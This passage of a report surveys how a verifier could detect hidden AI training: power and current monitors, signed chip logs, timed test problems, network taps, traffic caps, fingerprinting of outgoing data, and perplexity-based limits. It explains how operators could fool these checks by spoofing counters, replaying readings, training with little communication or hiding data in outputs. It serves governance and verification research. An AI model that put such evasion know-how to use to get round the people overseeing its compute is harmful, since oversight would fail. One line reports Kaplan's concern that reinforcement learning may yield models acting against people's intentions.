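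The experiment used 23.4 hours of current readings from one H200. The monitor checked a five-second window every second and raised an alarm when it had flagged three of the last five windows. The test day included 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Most of the 8.8 hours was idle time. The test included less than half an hour of ordinary inference, so although the monitor raised no false alarms during it, the true rate during ordinary inference could be as high as six an hour.

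Waiting for three flags out of five helps less than it might seem, because the windows overlap and one odd moment can affect several of them. A verifier looking for runs lasting days could instead require flags spread over hours, which would probably remove many brief false alarms.

The method also depends on good recordings of the permitted work. When the recordings left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A monitor like that is useless, but the verifier would notice the problem. It is worse if the operator trains while the verifier is making the recordings, because the monitor may then classify training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier supervise the recording and later test the monitor with known training that closely resembles permitted work. One recording session also isn't enough. In a rough test,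 a monitor based on recordings from a single day falsely flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

An alarm from this monitor means that the chip did something the operator had not declared. The cause could be hidden training, but it could also be a climate model or a paperwork error. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry. This approach would be manageable at a site with a short list of jobs. Nobody has tested it at a site where thousands of customers run whatever they like, and where the list of permitted work could be very long.

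### Who controls the reading

So far, the readings have been assumed to be genuine. The clamped probe could belong to the verifier, but the built-in counters report through software on the operator's machines. An operator who controls that software could invent the numbers, or replay readings from permitted work while the chip does something else. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier would fix this. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the H100 has no sealed log that would prevent it.

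How much this matters depends on whom the verifier suspects. A cloud company controls the machines it rents out, so it can read the counters without giving customers a chance to change them. Collecting readings on a large scale is also practical, since Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already does so to check locations. A regulator that trusts its country's cloud companies could therefore use the counters fairly soon. But under a treaty between rivals, a government might order its cloud companies to help it cheat.

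To make the counters trustworthy in that case, Rahman and Tajdari propose protecting the path from the sensors to the monitoring software, having the chip sign the readings, and preventing the operator from replacing the software.

In a signed log, the chip signs each entry with its secret key, as in the location checks, so the verifier can detect any later change to it. The signature doesn't show that the reading was true, and an operator could still delete entries. To reveal deletions, Baker and colleagues suggest that the chip count its entries in storage that the operator can't alter. Each entry could also record how much computing it covers, so a missing entry would leave some of the chip's time unexplained.

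Secure boot controls which software writes the log. When the chip starts, it checks the signature on its system software and refuses to run unapproved versions. The manufacturer usually approves the software, but Baker and colleagues think the verifier could do this instead. Secure boot stops the operator from swapping in software that labels everything as inference, unless the operator can switch secure boot off, as many chips now allow. It doesn't protect against mistakes in the approved software.

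Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. The verifier and the operator agree on a program, and the hardware lets only that program decrypt the data. A signature then confirms that the result came from the agreed program. The verifier could run its classifier on detailed logs this way, and the operator would know that only the verdict could be revealed.

With all three features, a chip could record much more than its power and temperature. Baker and colleagues describe certificates in which a chip confirms that a particular set of weights came from particular code and data, without showing any of them to the verifier. They think this could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other method. The certificates would replace guesses about utilization with a record of the work. Researchers would still need a way for the software to recognize weights or training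 data that the operator has deliberately mislabeled.

### Why present chips may not resist a state

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current AI chips, or the next generation, would withstand a determined government. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Hacking an up-to-date iPhone's secure boot is much harder than it was a decade ago, but few people would base an arms treaty on that progress.

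Companies also have commercial reasons to put speed ahead of extra security, which can slow a chip down or delay its release. According to Baker and colleagues, leading AI chips lack a separate section used only for security, which would be easier to protect. A manufacturer can update most of a chip's software, but flaws in its circuits or in the startup code burned into it are permanent. Replacing four million H100s to remove such a flaw would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each.

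Under an agreement between the United States and China, each side might have to trust chips that the other had designed or made, a problem ordinary customers don't have. To check for hidden changes, Baker and colleagues suggest taking a random sample of chips apart layer by layer, scanning them with an electron microscope and comparing the circuits with the published design. This would destroy the sampled chips, require companies to reveal valuable designs and miss any flaw in the design itself.

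Monfared and colleagues are also doubtful about Nvidia's confidential computing. Researchers have already broken it at low cost, and Nvidia says the feature isn't meant to stop advanced physical attacks. That weakness may be acceptable to a bank that rents chips from a company it mostly trusts. But under a treaty, the operator has the chips in its own building and may have a national laboratory to help attack them.

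A log from today's chips is probably too weak to be the only evidence in an agreement between hostile states. But Baker and colleagues say the chips' existing features might turn out to be secure enough, and cameras and inspections would make physical attacks riskier.

### Sensors outside the chip

A probe that belongs to the verifier avoids most of these problems. The operator could change its readings only by changing what the chip does or by tampering with the probe. The verifier can use seals and cameras to reduce the risk of tampering.

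A device inside the operator's servers could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues recommend simple devices with a published design. Both sides would inspect the devices, and the operator could limit their communications. The verifier would need millions of devices to have one per chip. Using one per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

An outside meter can also check the counters. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a household smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the chip's power counter. In ordinary work, each extra watt on the counter matched about one extra watt at the wall. The rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work but 180 to 230 watts in some of the disguised runs, an increase the chip's counters could not show. An operator who forged the counter readings would have to make them agree with the outside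 meter second by second. That seems much harder than inventing plausible numbers, though nobody has tested it at a data center.

Fine-grained sensors can also expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered models' designs and weights from physical signals. By the upper bound used earlier, a probe that takes 10 million 16-bit readings a second could in principle leak a trillion weights in 28 hours. Keeping only one reading in 256 would extend that to about ten months, with a small loss of accuracy, but a thousand probes at that reduced rate would together need only seven hours. The operator should therefore insist that a sealed device analyze the readings on site and report only the verdict.

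### Timed test problems

Monfared and colleagues propose a way to check a chip without trusting its counters, its software or the computer it sits in. The verifier sends the chip a problem and times the answer, which comes late if the chip is busy with something else.

The four kinds of problem tested include a search for a number whose hash meets a certain condition, which can use the whole chip at once. Another is a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the last, so extra processors can't speed it up. A third kind multiplies large matrices, which uses the same circuits as AI. In tests on an H100, the matrix problems took longer when a language model was running at the same time, and larger models caused longer delays.

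The fourth tests the chip's memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of it, three-quarters of the memory on a standard H100, with random data. At unpredictable times, it asks for a calculation that reads from scattered places in this data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. In the tests, this added more than 350 milliseconds, and the response times with and without the move didn't overlap. A language model with 72 billion weights was too big to fit beside the data and caused a clear delay.

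The memory test used little extra power and barely slowed models that fit in the remaining memory. The other problems had to run continuously, which used more power and slowed permitted work.

All four problems show whether a chip is busy or its memory is full, but not whether it is training. Monfared and colleagues didn't set thresholds or measure false-alarm rates, so nobody yet knows how many compliant chips would fail. The method seems best suited to chips that are supposed to be idle. It could give a verifier some evidence between inspections without a meter on every server.

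The test would be less useful at a site that serves customers. With 60 gigabytes of memory occupied, an H100 has about 20 left, so it can't run a large model alone. But 10,000 H100s would have 200 terabytes free in total, and a trillion 16-bit weights take up only two terabytes. A large training run could fit in the memory the test leaves free, even with the extra data that training needs.

An operator could also have an undeclared H100 respond in place of a declared one. This would gain the operator little if the verifier gave every chip different data, because the undeclared chip would have to keep 60 gigabytes of its own memory full.

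## Traffic between chips: volume, pattern and content

Thousands of chips sharing a hidden training run would have to exchange enormous amounts of data to keep working on the same model. This data travels along cables, where a device called a network tap can copy or measure it.

The simplest tap on the links between chips counts the bytes that pass. A faster tap also records when they pass, and the most intrusive kind records what they contain. A byte counter does not read the weights, and the volume alone is often enough to tell training from inference. The content can show which model was running, but checking that content usually requires a machine that holds the weights.

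### Why training moves so much data

The exchange of results that makes power use dip at the end of each training step also causes heavy traffic between chips. Developers usually train many copies of a model at once, each on its own group of chips. At the end of a step, every copy shares its gradient, a list with one number per weight giving the size and direction of the change needed.

For a model with a trillion weights and two bytes per number, a gradient takes up 2 terabytes. If a step lasts ten seconds, every copy has to send and receive about

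2 TB ÷ 10 s = 200 GB per second.

Copies that only serve customers have no reason to communicate with each other. Text averages about four bytes per token, so a group of chips handling a million tokens a second needs only 4 MB per second, a fifty-thousandth of what one copy of the trillion-weight model sends during training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts Google's total at 480 trillion text tokens a month. That comes to about 740 MB per second, still less than a two-hundredth of one copy's training traffic.

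Real chatbot services send more data than the text itself because they often wrap each token in its own set of labels, bringing the total to about 250 bytes per token (Cankaya, 2026, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*). At that size, a million tokens per second takes 250 MB per second, and training traffic is only 800 times as large. A verifier who wanted a tight limit would have to ask the operator to strip the labels first.

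Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the traffic between two servers with two A100s each. Training sent 1 to 3 GB per second between them, while answering text requests averaged about 10 KB per second.

Timing should differ too, since gradients pass in a burst at the end of each step, while customers' requests arrive irregularly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin couldn't see the bursts because their monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds, which blurred them into a flat line. They think a monitor accurate to the millisecond would be a separate project. A verifier can mostly do without one because the gap in volume is so large.

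### Why the position of the tap matters

The contrast applies to traffic between copies of a model, but not to traffic within a copy. A large model doesn't fit on a single chip, so the chips running it pass intermediate results to each other for every token, even during inference. If one chip sends 10,000 two-byte numbers to the next for each token, that is 20 kilobytes, 5,000 times the size of the token's text. At a million tokens per second, each such transfer moves 20 GB per second, and ten would match the training traffic in the example above.

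These groups can be fairly large. According to Cankaya, the Chinese company DeepSeek spreads one stage of inference over 4 servers and the other over 18 servers, or 144 chips. A byte counter inside such a group would record heavy traffic whether the chips were training or serving customers. The cables that leave the group would carry mostly gradients during training and mostly text when the chips were serving customers.

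A tap can also be placed too far out, where it misses traffic that stays below its level of the network. For example, a tap where the cables leave the building records no gradients from a training run that takes place entirely inside. Google's custom chips come in groups of more than 9,000, and Cankaya warns that a whole frontier training run could take place within one group without its traffic crossing a tap on the group's outer connections.

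### Capping the traffic between groups

A verifier could turn the contrast into a rule that the operator must divide its chips into groups, with fast connections within each group and a low speed limit on the cables between groups. The verifier could check the limit with a byte counter. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of around 128 chips, which are large enough for efficient inference but much smaller than the thousands of chips in a large training run.

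The proposed limits differ by a factor of more than a thousand. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, the company Lucid Computing's design for telling training from inference, proposes the loosest limit, which leaves plenty of room for customers who send images. The last column gives the time a group would need under each limit to send one 2-terabyte gradient, which takes ten seconds in the example above.

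| Source | Group | Limit | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | Rack of about 100 H100-equivalents | 100 KB per second | 231 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | One server | 1 MB per second | 23 days |
| Lucid Computing | Rack of 72 GB200s | 125 MB per second | 4.4 hours |

Any of these would make ordinary training across groups impractical. At the inference-only site, a cap that kept groups of 100 H100s from training together would raise the time needed to reach 10^26 FLOP from 12 days to 32 years, making that limit much easier to verify. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24, the cap would mainly give inspectors more time, because a single group could still complete a banned run in about four months.

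Sarbakysh and Moskvin have tested a prototype of the monitoring. All the inference they tried stayed under 1 MB per second, although image generation came close, peaking at about 700 KB per second. Their system also raises an alarm when a server sends more than 2 GB in an hour. A server that generated images at the peak rate for an hour would send 2.5 GB and trigger the alarm, so an image service would need a higher threshold.

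Their monitor is software on the operator's own machines, and they say it is trivial to spoof. A treaty between rivals would need separate devices, inspectors who know where every cable goes, and some assurance that no server contains a hidden radio.

Honest operators would also have to exceed the cap whenever they load a model, because loading 2 terabytes at 1 MB per second takes 23 days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the file through a server that the verifier trusts, which would first confirm that the model is permitted. If the server only compares the file's hash with a list, the check still doesn't involve inspecting the weights themselves.

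Slow connections also help operators, because a thief would need the same 23 days to copy the file out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic to protect its weights.

Lucid Computing would ask more of operators. A router that neither side controls alone would send each customer's request to a random group, so that groups couldn't use requests to pass data to a chosen partner. The groups could only run inference, so an AI agent's web searches and code would have to run elsewhere. Lucid Computing expects this to be the most burdensome part for developers.

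### Training that communicates less

Developers want groups of chips at distant sites to exchange data less often during training, which would also help a run fit under a cap on traffic. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in which each group trains alone for many steps before the groups combine their changes.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried DiLoCo on their two servers, combining changes every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The cable was idle most of the time, but traffic spiked to 150 to 200 MB per second, so the alarm still detected the run easily. Under a hard cap of 1 MB per second, sending the 100 GB would have taken 28 hours. Judging by the speeds they measured, training without DiLoCo took about an hour and a half to send its 10 TB.

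The looser cap leaves less margin. For a trillion-weight model with ten-second steps, combining every 500 steps cuts average traffic from 200 to 0.4 GB per second. That is 400 times the limit Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested but only about three times Lucid Computing's, so a moderate improvement in the methods could bring traffic below Lucid Computing's limit.

Researchers continue to make such improvements. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets groups continue without exact agreement, so chips spend less time idle, and its results are comparable or nearly identical to DiLoCo's. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) starts from the premise that DiLoCo already performs about as well as ordinary training.

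These methods can take little extra chip time. Lucid Computing cites a utilization of 36–41% for INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained over the internet, and 38–43% for Llama 3, a much larger model that Meta trained in the ordinary way. But utilization doesn't account for any extra examples a model needs to reach the same quality, and INTELLECT-1 was far smaller than a frontier model. It is still uncertain how well these methods would work on a frontier model over a capped connection.

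Lucid Computing relies on a second obstacle, memory. DiLoCo assumes each group can hold a full copy of the model. Training a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times Lucid Computing's guess for the current frontier, would take about 480 terabytes of memory, and a rack of 72 GB200s has 13.5 terabytes. Each copy would have to span at least 36 racks, which would need to exchange data constantly. Lucid Computing estimates that such a run would need at least 350 times the usual chip-hours.

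That estimate came from an AI research tool, and the company has not yet built the system. The estimate also applies only to models much bigger than today's. At the same 8 bytes of memory per weight, a trillion-weight model needs 8 terabytes and fits in one rack, so memory is no longer an obstacle. Lucid Computing concedes that its guarantees are weaker for models below the current frontier.

Reinforcement learning may be a larger gap. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that caps might barely slow reinforcement learning, because most of its computing goes into running the model, which caps permit.

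### Fingerprints of everything that passes

A verifier can't use byte counts to tell a permitted model from a forbidden one when both are only answering questions. The verifier also needs to know the content of the traffic, but operators won't hand over their customers' conversations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) addresses this problem with the fingerprinting devices mentioned earlier.

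The device sends the verifier only a hash of each batch of data. The operator keeps the data for later checks in a sealed room. The verifier randomly picks which batches to check, and the sampling arithmetic is the same as for chip inventories.

Storing this traffic takes considerable but manageable space. Cankaya estimates that a site with 200,000 chips exchanges about 600 gigabits a second with its customers, or roughly 6.5 petabytes a day before compression.

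Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. An optical splitter, which is little more than two glass fibers fused together, sits on the connection to the verifier and gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends. The operator can compute the same hashes and confirm that nothing else has left. Another part of the device rewrites unused fields in each packet and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so the operator can't hide messages in the fields or the timing. When the device needs a random number, each side commits to one before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

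This method doesn't detect secret work directly. It tries to stop the results from leaving the building, on the theory that a hidden training run is of little use if nobody can get the model out. That works only if the verifier can explain nearly all the outgoing data. The small mismatches that a checker has to tolerate when it repeats work leave some room for hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues put the room at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to

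200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to send out a terabyte in under three days. They assume the worst, with every chip busy and the operator in control of every output. Even so, they consider this by far the largest remaining leak.

Repeating the computation exactly would nearly close this gap. Cankaya's draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) argues that exact repetition is possible for inference if the operator records details such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. A reader replied that training is much harder to repeat exactly, since it involves far more software and any update could break the match. Cankaya agrees that training is a different problem and would start with inference, relying on tests of finished models until checks on training are ready.

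Nobody has built the fingerprinting device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

### What the sealed room needs

The taps never need the weights, but the sealed room does, because it repeats the work. If the room reported only a match or a mismatch, the verifier would still have no access to the weights. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* goes well beyond that, proposing at least three computers in the room, supplied by the operator, the verifier and a third party, so the verifier's own machine would run the model. The room would also accept new checking programs at any time, including AI inspectors that judge what customers used the model for. A verifier who can keep choosing new programs can in effect query the model, which goes beyond verification without access to the weights. The tests of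 finished models that Cankaya would use in the meantime also go beyond it.

The design makes theft less likely because no result leaves the room until the computers agree on it, and the operator can see everything that goes out. But an operator that refuses to let outsiders run its model would still refuse this design.

Zero-knowledge proofs might avoid the problem. They let anyone check mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result, without seeing the private numbers behind it. The operator could run the model itself and send the verifier a proof. Cankaya cites a system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of the requests broke the rules, even at a site with 200,000 chips.

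If zkLLM's trend continues, proofs for a model 100 times the size would take perhaps only ten times as long. Rounding is a harder problem, because these proofs work with whole numbers while AI chips round decimals at every step, so the proved answer can differ slightly from the one the chip computed. Reproducing that rounding inside a proof is still an open research problem.

### Encryption and copper

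Encryption doesn't affect byte counts, and it hinders content checks less than one might expect. Cankaya says most frontier AI still runs on unencrypted internal networks, and operators that do encrypt traffic usually hold the keys and can save them for use in the sealed room. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a system that fingerprints the encrypted traffic itself.

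Confidential computing is the exception, because it hides the keys even from the operator. Nvidia plans to extend it across its processors and the connections between them. The technology could one day make a chip's own logs trustworthy, but it would also make content taps less useful, so the parties to an agreement might have to choose between confidential computing and content taps on some cables.

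Copper connections are harder to tap because optical splitters work only on glass fiber. The fastest connections, inside servers and racks, are usually copper. Tapping them requires either electronics that read and resend the signal or a modified switch, and both require the manufacturer's cooperation. Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before anyone could start production.

The number of chips that can exchange traffic out of sight of a monitor on the optical cables is growing. Nvidia's current racks join 72 chips by copper, and a version with 576 is coming. At the speed Lucid Computing assumes, a 72-chip rack would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 40 days without sending a gradient through any optical cable. With 576 chips of the same speed, it would take about five days.

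To observe that traffic, a verifier would need a device next to each chip. Baker and colleagues discuss "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (FlexHEGs), in which equipment that both sides have examined intercepts the data a chip exchanges with others and compares it with the declared work. The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip, so they wouldn't help much with chips already in use. A device in that position might also be able to block work. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any blocking, because otherwise whoever controls the devices could shut down a rival's computing.

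### What retrofitting would cost

Taps at the edge of a data center are cheap. Even if traffic were 100 times Cankaya's estimate, the parts for a site with 200,000 chips would cost about $885,000, roughly 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data center.

Taps inside the building would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% of the data center's price, or $19 million to $140 million for a site like Colossus 1. The outgoing connections of a 256-chip unit can carry about 200 trillion bits a second, which is too much to record in full, so Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every fiber and having a switch pick one at random to examine. The verifier would capture perhaps 0.01% of the traffic, but the operator wouldn't know which part. Splitters also take some of the light, and Cankaya expects even a small loss to cause more failures on connections already close to their limits.

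The building around the taps also needs to be secured, since an operator might try to communicate with its own chips by radio or through the power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections, and estimates that the parts would cost under 1% of the cluster's price, not counting guards and inspectors.

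## Algorithmic efficiency: why a fixed computing limit allows more capable AI each year

A limit of 10^26 FLOP for training a model would weaken every year, even if the equipment described so far let the verifier detect every violation, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. It improves when developers find better network designs, better training data or better ways of adjusting the weights. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* allows a model that would once have taken

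*C* × *g*^*t* FLOP.

If *g* = 3, then after two years a cap of 10^26 allows the same capability that originally required 9 × 10^26. To hold capability constant, the cap would have to fall to *C* ÷ *g*^*t*, which by then is about 1.1 × 10^25.

Researchers call the combined effect of more computing and better algorithms "effective compute". *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines its growth between two models as how many times more computing the earlier team would have needed to match the later model. The definition assumes that the team uses the algorithms of its time and has about three months to adapt them. If the later model used twice the computing, and its algorithms needed half as much computing for the same result, effective compute grew fourfold. Chip counts and power meters can detect only the doubling in computing.

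### How fast efficiency has grown

One way to estimate *g* is to compare how much computing equally capable models from different years took to train. The best-known historical estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who analyzed hundreds of language models in 2024. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), they found that better algorithms had raised efficiency more than 10,000-fold in ten years, while the computing used in training rose ten-million-fold. A 10,000-fold gain over that period is a factor of about 2.5 a year.

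A cap on computing would probably have reduced that factor of 2.5 a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the gains (measured on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of computing) to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. One was the move from LSTMs, an older network design, to the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, which developers adopted after the Chinchilla model of 2022. If the same 88% applied to the whole 10,000-fold gain, all other changes combined would have contributed a factor of about three over the decade, or 12% a year.

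*g* probably depends on how high the cap is. A discovery like the Transformer would raise efficiency less under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP than under a limit of 10^26, so the lower limit should weaken more slowly. The 88% figure relies on extrapolating from experiments, so the difference could be smaller than it looks. But if two discoveries did produce most of the gain, efficiency grows in jumps, and a ten-year average is a poor guide to the next two years.

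### METR's assessment of Anthropic

More recent evidence mostly concerns how fast AI's abilities are growing, which depends on both computing and efficiency. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. The change came at about the time developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

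In November 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

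*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current speed-up in AI progress. This makes a computing cap less effective, since it means the extra progress came from things a cap doesn't limit. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

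Some readers of the report doubt that AI is the main cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to give its researchers more chips for experiments as AI made them more productive. When Tadepalli accounts for those chips, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024, when coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused it. Anthropic may have gotten the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later.

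If Anthropic was catching up, its progress might slow again, and a regulator could make one large cut to the computing cap before returning to smaller ones. If AI is speeding up its own development, each cut may have to be larger than the last.

### Lowering the cap on a schedule

The simplest response to rising efficiency is to lower the cap every year. Scher and colleagues would allow changes to their proposed treaty's thresholds after it takes effect, but knowing how far to lower them is difficult.

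The next table starts from a cap of 10^26 FLOP and *g* = 3, then applies METR's estimates. If progress runs at *m* times the old pace, one year brings *m* years of gains, so *g* becomes 3^*m*. This assumes that efficiency sped up by as much as test scores did. If growth in computing did not speed up, efficiency must have sped up by more than test scores did.

| Pace compared with before | *g* | Cap after two years that holds ability constant | Time until the cap falls to 10^24 |
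|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 3.0 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 8.9 × 10^24 | 3.8 years |
| 1.4 | 4.7 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 3.0 years |
| 1.9 | 8.1 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| 2.9 | 24 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

The right cap after two years differs by a factor of about 50 between METR's lowest and highest estimates. Negotiators who picked the middle of the range could easily set the cap several times too high or too low.

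They would also struggle to get better numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A company's efficiency gains are trade secrets, and inspectors can't infer them from its chips or electricity use. Under a treaty, each government would have to tell its rival how good its algorithms were, and would have a reason to understate its progress, because reporting slower progress would mean a smaller cut to the computing limit.

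Lower caps are also harder to verify. A site with 1,000 H100s draws too little power to stand out. It would take years to reach 10^26 FLOP but 18 days to reach 1.5 × 10^24. Within a few years, falling caps therefore reach the range where hidden sites are hardest to find and a large declared site can break the limit in hours.

A falling cap also creates a risk if the agreement ends suddenly, because the old chips and everything researchers had learned in the meantime would still be available. After two years at *g* = 3, a developer released from the cap could do a run of 10^26 FLOP that achieves as much as a run nine times larger would have at the start. Larsen, Lifland and Westover call this stored-up progress an overhang. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), they note that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates one, and consider it a net harm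 only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained.

### Restricting research into efficiency

To protect the cap, an agreement could try to stop people from finding better algorithms. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence, including work on better training algorithms, as well as research that would make the treaty harder to verify. They would enforce the ban mainly through interviews and whistleblowers.

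Those methods don't require access to model weights, but they depend heavily on people. Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how well whistleblower programs work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Developing a new training algorithm may take only a few researchers, so few people may know about it. It is also hard to define which research to forbid, since a method that reduces the computing needed to train a medical model might do the same for any other model.

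Restricting the computing used for research would be easier to check. Tadepalli's argument uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Labor here includes work done by AI. Under this formula, halving research compute slows progress by about 27%. But if AI increased the amount of labor tenfold, progress would still be about 3.5 times as fast with no extra chips, and offsetting that speedup would require cutting research compute by a factor of 17. The exponents are uncertain, and a real laboratory might run out of useful experiments well before that point. Still, Tadepalli concludes that the importance of research compute is a reason to restrict it. Chip records are directly relevant only to this kind of research restriction.

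The verifier would have to know which jobs counted as research. Sensors can often distinguish training from inference, but an experiment with a new algorithm and a routine training run for a permitted product look much the same. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic offers to report how it allocates its computing and how much of its AI research is done by AI, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures from inside the company. That could work well for a company that wants to cooperate, but a rival government might want to see the experiments for itself.

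A low compute cap may help the verifier somewhat. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that the largest efficiency gains appear only in large runs. If so, the cap would make some of these gains hard to discover and leave others with little value. A country could still develop an algorithm in secret and save it until it left the agreement.

### Limiting ability: OpenAI's perplexity proposal

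An agreement could avoid estimating *g* altogether by limiting what models can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. It describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If *p*_*i* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

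log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*_1 + ln *p*_2 + … + ln *p*_*N*).

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. Lower numbers mean better predictions, so a limit on perplexity is a minimum that developers agree not to go below.

Developers would measure log-perplexity after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. In a passage reprinted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would agree on a limit and keep their models above it until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

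A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a computing cap because nobody has to predict how fast algorithms will improve. A better pretraining algorithm lowers perplexity, which uses up some of the developer's allowance. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment making much the same point, that perplexity is a better basis for pacing than computing alone because so much of the recent acceleration comes from efficiency.

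OpenAI also published measurements of 13 of its models on code from its own software. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Like Anthropic, OpenAI may partly have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. Regulators would have had to predict that jump when setting a cap on computing, but under a limit on perplexity they could have detected it by testing the model.

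### Kaplan's reply, and ways around the limit

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with the company's own measurements and three objections to using perplexity as a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomes the proposal but points out that perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

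A limit on perplexity would miss large differences in ability between OpenAI's past models. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Kaplan's comparison of these models on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same perplexity but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149, but GPT-4.5 had the lower perplexity, so the limit would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

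Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily raise a model's measured perplexity without making it less able. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites another objection from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the delay to find better training methods, which is the overhang problem again.

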